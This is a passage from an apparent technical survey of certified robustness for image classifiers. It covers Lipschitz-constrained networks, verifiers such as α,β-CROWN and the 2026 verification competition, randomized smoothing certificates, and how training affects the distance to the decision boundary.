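| None | 0.142 | 0.356 |
| Reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour value | 0.102 | 0.262 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 |

The transformations no longer inflated the score. This answers Goodfellow's example for an evaluator who knows which layer hides the gradient, but it does not give a certificate. Reduction to 3 bits turns a brightness of 31 into 0 and leaves 32 unchanged, so a tiny change across that threshold becomes a jump of 32 steps. The network with this transformation therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its score comes from gradients that leave out the jumps, so the true boundary could be much closer than the score indicates.

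Without any transformation, a Carlini–Wagner search on the same images found adversarial examples at average distances of 0.206 and 0.528. The CLEVER scores were lower, as a lower bound should be, but the scores and the attack distances could both still be above the true distance.

### Why multiplying layer constants gives tiny radii

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants is an easy way to compute a valid constant for the whole network. For example, if one function magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two in sequence magnify them by at most 6. In $\ell_2$, the constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

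The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as possible. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million. With a logit margin of 2, the certified radius would be about 0.0000013 instead of 1.41.

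Loose constants for single layers compound in the same way. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) correct two constants that appear in the literature as 1, giving 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Using 1 for the sigmoid in a network with ten sigmoid layers makes the product $4^{10}$ times too large, again about a million.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Tighter upper bounds account for how neighbouring layers interact. One method, LipSDP, combines the known range of each activation function's slope (0 to 1 for a ReLU) with all the weight matrices in one large optimization problem. Solving this problem takes far more computation as depth increases. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits a more general form of the problem into a sequence of small ones, roughly one per layer, so the computation grows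 only in proportion to depth.

They also use the location of the input. Within a small ball, some ReLUs may receive only negative values and have slope 0, while others may receive only positive values and have slope 1. Each layer's narrower ranges tighten the calculation for the next layer. As the ball shrinks, the constant approaches the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre, which is the slope that a first-order estimate uses. Unlike that slope, the constant is guaranteed to bound the network's rate of change throughout the ball. A very small ball gives a tight constant, but Hein and Andriushchenko's formula cannot certify a radius larger than the ball.

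### Layers that preserve length

A more radical solution is to build the network so that the product is accurate. An orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W=I$, rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so it has no worst direction that could fail to line up with the next layer's. A network that alternates orthogonal matrices with activation functions whose Lipschitz constant is 1 is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

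Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal by itself. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint. An early method added a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the training loss, which leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal and so gives no strict constant. Most later methods train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and convert it to an orthogonal one. For example, $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ is always orthogonal, and for two-by-two matrices it is simply a rotation. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025, uses the block reflection

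$$I-2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top,$$

which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of $\theta$'s columns and leaves the rest alone.

Convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are harder to constrain. BRONet transforms the image into spatial frequencies and makes the matrix for each frequency orthogonal, which requires arithmetic with complex numbers.

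In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoided convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Its optimizer updates these matrices along the surface of orthogonal matrices, using an approximation that takes little compute and works because each step is small. It removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

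The activation function also affects the margins. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but an inactive unit passes on no change, so the scores may vary more slowly than the constant allows and have smaller margins than they could. For example, the absolute value $|x|$ has a constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. This requires two weight matrices with norms of $\sqrt2$ each, for a product of 2, and scaling them down to norm 1 halves the output.

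Sorting activations do not have this problem. MinMax, for example, sorts each pair of values. If the first layer produces $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MinMax turns it into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and weights of $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ then give exactly $|x|$, with every norm equal to 1. Anil and colleagues proved that networks using GroupSort, which sorts larger groups, can approximate any scalar-valued Lipschitz function without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for $\ell_\infty$ and does not carry over directly to the $\ell_2$ certificate. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which can reproduce MinMax after a suitable rotation.

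### Training for a larger margin

A 1-Lipschitz network always produces valid certificates, but the certified radii can be close to zero without suitable training. Certifying a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of at least $\sqrt2\times36/255\approx0.20$. If two images at distance $D$ receive different labels, their certified radii cannot add up to more than $D$, so their margins cannot add up to more than $\sqrt2D$.

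The simplest suitable loss is a hinge, $\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,\varepsilon-M)$, where $M$ is now the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It penalizes every training image whose margin is too small to certify radius $\varepsilon$. A common alternative subtracts a fixed offset from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, which pushes that logit to exceed the others by more than the offset. BRONet's loss gives less weight to increasing margins that are already large, leaving more of the network's capacity for the other images.

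The choice of constant also affects training, even though rescaling a finished network changes no radius. Cross-entropy depends on the absolute size of the logits, so a network limited to small logits trains differently from one allowed large ones. Chiron and colleagues report that a lower constant favours robustness and a higher one favours accuracy. Their method, LiST, adjusts the constant after each pass through the data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. This is a reasonable way to choose a compromise, but it isn't guaranteed to suit an application that needs a particular radius.

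### Certified accuracies so far

Hu and colleagues report the percentages below for BRONet and LipNeXt, with all radii measured in $\ell_2$. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of downsized photographs.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
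| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
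| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These radii are small. In a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about two thirds of a step each.

Much of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size. Its ImageNet version has two billion parameters, compared with BRONet's 86 million. When BRONet also trained on generated images, its certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 40.7%, half a point below that of LipNeXt trained without them. At similar sizes on CIFAR-10, a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt led BRONet by 0.6 points at a radius of 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. Being able to use more parameters is still progress, because earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving at much smaller sizes.

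At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%. Networks can also trade results at one radius for results at another. An older design, AOL, certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than either network did without generated images, but its ordinary accuracy was 71.6%.

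The certificates take very little computation, which matters most for large outputs. Massena and colleagues built Lipschitz networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius, and because different pixels have separate logits, the squares of the radii add up. Changing the predicted classes of two pixels with radii of 0.3 and 0.4 takes a perturbation of at least $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. To find how many pixels' classes an attacker could change within a given distance, they sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares from the smallest. This was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing can also be seen as a Lipschitz method, because averaging over noise limits how fast the averaged prediction can change.

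### When the certificate equals the distance

The radius $M/(\sqrt2L)$ is smaller than the boundary distance wherever the scores change more slowly than the constant allows. With two classes, if the score difference $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $|g(x)|$ is at most the boundary distance. If the gradient of $g$ also has length exactly 1, moving against it from a point where $g(x)$ is positive lowers $g$ by 1 per unit of movement. The path reaches the boundary after a length of $g(x)$, so the boundary is at most that far away, and $g(x)$ equals the distance.

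Brau and colleagues call models designed this way signed distance classifiers, because the sign of the score gives the class and the absolute value gives the distance to the decision boundary. Dividing the linear function $3x_1+4x_2-10$ by 5, the length of its gradient, produces such a classifier. At (5, 5) the new score is 5, which is the exact $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary.

For a nonlinear network, a smooth score with unit gradient around the boundary is guaranteed to equal the distance to the boundary only near the boundary. The distance cannot, in general, be smooth everywhere. For example, if a class occupies the interval from 0 to 2 on a line, the distance rises to 1 at the midpoint and then falls, with a sharp corner at the midpoint because both ends are equally near.

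### Why attention has no finite constant

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does not fit this scheme without modification. Its attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

A tiny case is enough to show the problem. Take three tokens, each represented by one number, with values $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The first token's output is 0. If its value increases slightly from 0, its dot products favour $s$ over $-s$, and the output rises at a rate of

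$$\frac{1+2s^2}{3}.$$

The rate is 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$, and no finite bound holds for every $s$. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved the general result for every $\ell_p$ norm in 2021. A finite Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs are confined to a bounded region, but the example suggests how large it can be.

Replacing the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the length of the text. LipsFormer replaces every transformer component that lacks a finite constant, including layer normalization, which magnifies changes without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Text also needs a different measure of change, such as edit distance, for which Abad Rocamora and colleagues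 have derived Lipschitz certificates using other kinds of layers.

### From theorem to working program

The certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but a program that computes it can still be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) tested the public certifier for GloRo, a method that trains networks to have certifiable margins. They started with an ordinary classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last, which leaves the function essentially unchanged.

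The certifier reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. This happened because the certifier rescaled intermediate results incorrectly, which made it compute tiny Lipschitz constants when a layer's weights were very small.

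Another bug made the program certify an input at any radius if its logits were all equal. Such an input is on the decision boundary, so its true distance is zero.

Even a correct version of the program's method would be unsafe, because it used power iteration, which can underestimate a matrix's spectral norm and so make the certified radius too large. Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by $W^\top W$, and measures how much $W$ stretches the result. No vector stretches by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W^\top W$, computes the Frobenius norm, and takes a root to undo the repeated squaring. The Frobenius norm is never less than the spectral norm, so this estimate approaches the spectral norm from above.

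For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the true norm is 2. Starting power iteration from (1, 1) gives:

| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration started from (0, 1), it would stay at 1 forever and double the certified radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and used a program verifier to check its code against the definition of robustness. On an MNIST network trained for certification, their program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, only slightly fewer than the 95.76% certified by the unverified one. Attacks failed on 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of test images were robust but not certified. At least on an easy dataset, the certified robustness of a network trained this way can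 be close to its true robustness.

Rounding inside the classifier can also make a certificate false. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The deployed network is therefore not Lipschitz. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the verified program and found them for all three networks he tried. They occurred only at radii of about 0.000002 or less with ordinary 32-bit numbers, but at radii between roughly 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit numbers.

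At the standard radii, Murray found no false certificates for test images on the networks as trained. He then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors obscure small differences between scores. The tampered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the program certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another valid image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued.

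Murray's remedy keeps the exact network's constant and adds an allowance for rounding. A certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ then requires

$$f_i(x)-f_j(x)\ >\ L_{ij}\,\varepsilon+E_{ij}$$

for every rival $j$, where $E_{ij}$ limits the effect of rounding at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. This rejected all the false certificates he had found and cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovered most of the loss. His tests used fully connected networks far smaller than LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train with a 16-bit format that keeps even fewer digits than the one he tested. Brau and colleagues warn that such a network's constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final check.

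## Certified distance from verification and from randomized smoothing

Lipschitz certificates are rarely large unless the network was designed and trained for them. Verification and randomized smoothing can both start from an existing network. A verifier tries to prove that no change to the input within a given radius alters the network's decision. Randomized smoothing uses the network to build a new classifier, which returns the class the network predicts most often on noisy copies of the input. The certificate applies to this new classifier, not the original network.

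### A yes-or-no question at one radius

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the decision stays the same everywhere within that radius of the input. Brau and colleagues call it complete if it returns a counterexample whenever the decision can change. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the decision is stable.

Bisection turns these answers into a distance. Suppose an attack has found an adversarial example at distance 0.08, so the boundary distance is between 0 and 0.08. The verifier first tests a radius of 0.04. A proof raises the lower limit to 0.04, and a counterexample brings the upper limit down to 0.04 or less. Each answer at least halves the interval, so after ten answers it is narrower than 0.0001.

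When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the result does not justify lowering the upper limit on the distance. The search can continue at smaller radii, but the final certified radius may be well below the true distance. Radii close to the true distance also tend to be the hardest to verify, because the lowest score within the radius is then close to zero and even slightly loose bounds cannot determine its sign.

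### Solving a two-neuron network exactly

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, whose score difference is

$$g(x) = 3-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At (0, 0) the score difference is 3. To check the decision at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1.2, we can find the lowest score difference that each of the four on-off patterns allows when both coordinates stay between −1.2 and 1.2.

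| First unit | Second unit | Score difference | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $3-2x_1$ | 0.6 |
| on | off | $3-x_1-x_2$ | 0.6 |
| off | on | $3-x_1+x_2$ | 0.6 |
| off | off | 3 | 3 |

Every value is positive, so the decision cannot change. At a radius of 1.6, the first three values fall to −0.2, and (1.6, 0) is a counterexample. The boundary distance is exactly 1.5.

Larger networks have far too many patterns to list, so exact solvers try to rule out many at once. Katz and colleagues built their 2017 verifier on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. An SMT solver treats each unit's state as a true-or-false variable and looks for a combination that allows $g\le0$. In the example, it might first assume that the first unit is off. The score is then at least 0.6 whether the second unit is on or off, so the solver records that any counterexample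 must have the first unit on, and it skips both patterns with that unit off. It rules out "second unit off" in the same way. With both units on, the score is again at least 0.6, so there is no counterexample.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same problem as linear inequalities plus some variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Its output $y$ and a switch $a$, which must be 0 or 1, satisfy

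$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=z$, and setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$. A general-purpose solver then minimizes $g$ under these constraints. It can also minimize the size of the change to the network's input subject to $g\le0$, which gives the distance without bisection. A unit needs no switch $a$ if its input cannot change sign within the radius, so the difficulty depends on how many units have inputs that might change sign.

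*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could express.

### Bounding the scores layer by layer

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. In the example, each ReLU's input lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ at radius $\varepsilon$, so each output is at most $2\varepsilon$ and $g\ge3-4\varepsilon$. This certifies a radius of 0.75, half the true distance. Multiplying the two layers' Lipschitz constants gives the same 0.75. The bound is loose because one output reaches its maximum only when $x_2=\varepsilon$ and the other only when $x_2=-\varepsilon$.

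CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps linear functions of the input instead of bare intervals, so opposing effects can cancel. A ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of its input range:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The mixed-integer constraints imply the same inequality if the switch may take any value between 0 and 1. In the example the line is $z/2+\varepsilon$. Adding the lines for the two units cancels $x_2$ and leaves

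$$g(x)\ \ge\ 3-x_1-2\varepsilon\ \ge\ 3-3\varepsilon,$$

which certifies a radius of 1. At 1.2 the bound is −0.6, so the method answers "unknown", although the decision is stable.

For other norms, the last step subtracts the radius times the dual norm of the linear function's slopes. If a higher ReLU output raises the score, the method uses a line below the ReLU instead. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

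### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the looseness by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. Suppose a verifier at radius 1.2 splits on whether the first unit is on or off. If it is off, the linear bound on the second unit gives a score of at least 0.6, so this branch is done. If it is on, the lower bound on the score is still −0.6, so the verifier splits again on the second unit. Both new branches have scores of at least 0.6, which completes the proof.

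The proof took three branches, while a full enumeration would check four patterns. The saving can be much larger in a large network, because one good bound may close a branch that contains most of the patterns. In the worst case, the verifier still has to split every uncertain unit.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it runs optimized linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), and its β component incorporates each split's condition into the bounds. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxed problem, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, split the input range when a network is small.

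### What current verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, in which thirteen verifiers attempted 3,373 questions in the main track. It answered 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second, with 3,108 answers, was Vibecheck, which two Stony Brook researchers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that runs a PGD attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Finding counterexamples is evidently much easier than proving that none exist. Branch and bound probably accounts for much of the difference in proofs between SuperSimple and the other verifiers, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

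The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five groups of questions. The first is about networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the rest are about image classifiers.

| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
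| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the ACAS Xu queries once took days, and the time limit is now 116 seconds per query. Parameter count does not reliably predict difficulty. The verifier resolved all 18 queries about VGG-16, although some of them allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but 77 of 200 queries about them remained unresolved at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 1/255, with 100 seconds for each. These proportions are not certified robust accuracies, because the designers of the image benchmarks removed many easy cases.

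The way a network is written can also affect how hard it is to certify a distance. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that units with a fixed state become uncertain. This makes the proof harder, even though the function and its boundary distance stay the same.

The competition report's best figures for a whole test set come from six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

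| Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

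Verification timed out on so many inputs that the wider network may be more robust than the narrower one, despite its lower certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the narrower network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wider one's from 60.3% to 74.6%.

Eight of the thirteen verifiers, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong result or an invalid counterexample. Such errors are easy to miss when nobody knows the right answer. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than any rival. But the designers had removed most images with adversarial examples, so the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof. SoundnessBench addresses this by including hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

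### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing never looks inside the network, so its size and design don't matter. Given a base classifier, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier would choose most often if every coordinate of the input received independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues certify an input as follows:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class.
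2. Classify a fresh, much larger batch and count the votes for that class. Reusing the first batch would favour whichever class happened to do well in it.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit $p_A$ on the class's true share of the votes. The limit may be wrong with a small chosen probability, usually 0.001. The share of any other class is then at most $p_B=1-p_A$.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the class and its certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

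The radius, measured in $\ell_2$, is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With noise of 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. As *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes, a separate limit on the runner-up's share can give a larger radius. If the runner-up had at most 0.05 and other classes the rest, the radius would be 0.73.

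### Why the radius holds

Cohen and colleagues sketch the proof for two classes. Suppose an adversary moves the input by $\delta$. We know only that the base classifier gives class A at least a share $p_A$ of the votes around the original input. They then look for the base classifier that meets this condition and would lose class A the most votes after the move.

Shifting the centre of the noise by $\delta$ makes points ahead of the input in that direction more likely and points behind it less likely. The worst-case classifier therefore divides the space with a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$, assigning the points behind it to class A and the points ahead of it to class B. This is the same argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

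Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. For class A to win a share of $p_A$, the flat boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the original input. After the move it is $\|\delta\|_2$ closer, and class A's share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the certified radius when $p_B=1-p_A$. In the worked example, the boundary is 0.64 away. In the worst case, a move of 0.3 reduces class A's share to 75% and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%.

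No method can certify a larger radius from the two shares alone, because the flat classifier has those shares and changes its decision just beyond $R$. A real network's regions are not flat, so its smoothed version may be more robust than the certificate guarantees.

Brau and colleagues derive the same formula using Lipschitz constants. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a smoothed vote share gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. The difference between two such functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the difference at $x$ by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$.

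### What the certificate costs and covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still change its decision after a tiny perturbation, so $R$ is not a lower bound on the base network's distance to its decision boundary. To have the guarantee in deployment, a system must use the smoothed classifier, which predicts by majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

The number of votes also limits the radius. Suppose class A gets 90% of the votes, with noise of σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001. The certified radius is about 0.38 with 100 noisy copies and about 0.61 with 10,000, close to the 0.64 it would be if the true share were known to be 90%. Even a unanimous vote cannot prove a share of 100%, so the certified radius is at most $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

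With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a radius for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware. Predicting a class without a radius takes fewer copies. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An adversary can exploit this by making the vote closer. In the worked case, a move of 0.6 is within the certified radius but could reduce the winning share to 53%, and 100 copies are often too few to decide a vote that close.

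The base classifier must also work on very noisy images. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.5 per colour value has an $\ell_2$ size of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Later methods first pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, often an image-generating diffusion model. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

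Denoisers make errors, so the classifier may receive images unlike those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as damaging as possible. The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of Cohen and colleagues and that of a 2022 method by Carlini and colleagues, which trains the classifier on ordinary denoised images.

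| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001. Their noise level was 0.5 for radii up to 1.5 and 1.0 for larger radii, which gave ordinary accuracies of 79% and 68% respectively. They tested only 100 photographs, so each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Even with that error, the progress since 2019 is clear, but the lead over the 2022 method is less certain.

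The denoiser-based method certified 69.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. SmoothAdv, an older method without a denoiser, certified more images at 0.25 (74.9%) but fewer at 1.0 (39.6%).

Choosing the noise level involves a similar trade-off, because more noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail and lowers accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the best level varies widely between images, so they choose it separately for each. An adversary could then perturb the input so that a different level is chosen, which would invalidate the proof. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level, and certify that the choice stays the same near the input. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up. The second classifier increases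 the computation needed for inference by about 60%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than with earlier ways of adapting the noise to the input, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75.

### Choosing between certificates

| Certificate | Tightness | Cost per input | Guarantee | Model it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | Usually loose, unless design and training keep the constant accurate | One forward pass | Deterministic | A network with a known finite constant |
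| Bound propagation | Looser with more uncertain units | Low, but rises with network size | Deterministic, or "unknown" | The network itself |
| Complete verification | Exact if it finishes | Seconds to days, exponential at worst | Deterministic, with a counterexample if the answer is no | The network itself |
| Randomized smoothing | Best possible from the vote shares alone | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes | Holds with a chosen probability | The smoothed version of any classifier |

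The deterministic guarantees also depend on correct code and careful treatment of rounding.

On ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, smoothing certified 64% of images, while the Lipschitz network LipNeXt certified 22.4%. Smoothing needed 10,000 passes per image through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, while LipNeXt needed one pass. At small radii, Lipschitz networks can certify more images than smoothing. LipNeXt certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.14, above the 75.2% ordinary accuracy of Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier.

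The verification results aren't directly comparable with the $\ell_2$ results because they use $\ell_\infty$. A proof at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 covers a change of two brightness steps to every colour value at once, with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.43, but not a change of three steps to a single value, with an $\ell_2$ size of only 0.012.

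## How training changes margins, and what margins predict

Estimates, searches and certificates all apply to a trained network. The distance between its decision boundary and the data depends heavily on its training, and ordinary training does little to keep that distance large.

### Boundary distance during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for 40 passes over Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. After each pass, they used DeepFool to estimate the average distance from 1,000 images to the decision boundary. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first pass, then fell and never returned to that peak. It was still falling when the error rate had almost stopped changing.

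Overfitting is unlikely to explain why the distance to the boundary fell during training. Test images were no closer to the boundary than training images, and the distance fell even while test error was improving. The network's capacity isn't the cause either, because the same architecture behaved differently under adversarial training. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples from PGD, the average distance stayed high and declined only slightly, and on handwritten digits it rose. PGD limited the $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbations, but the $\ell_2$ distances also stayed high.

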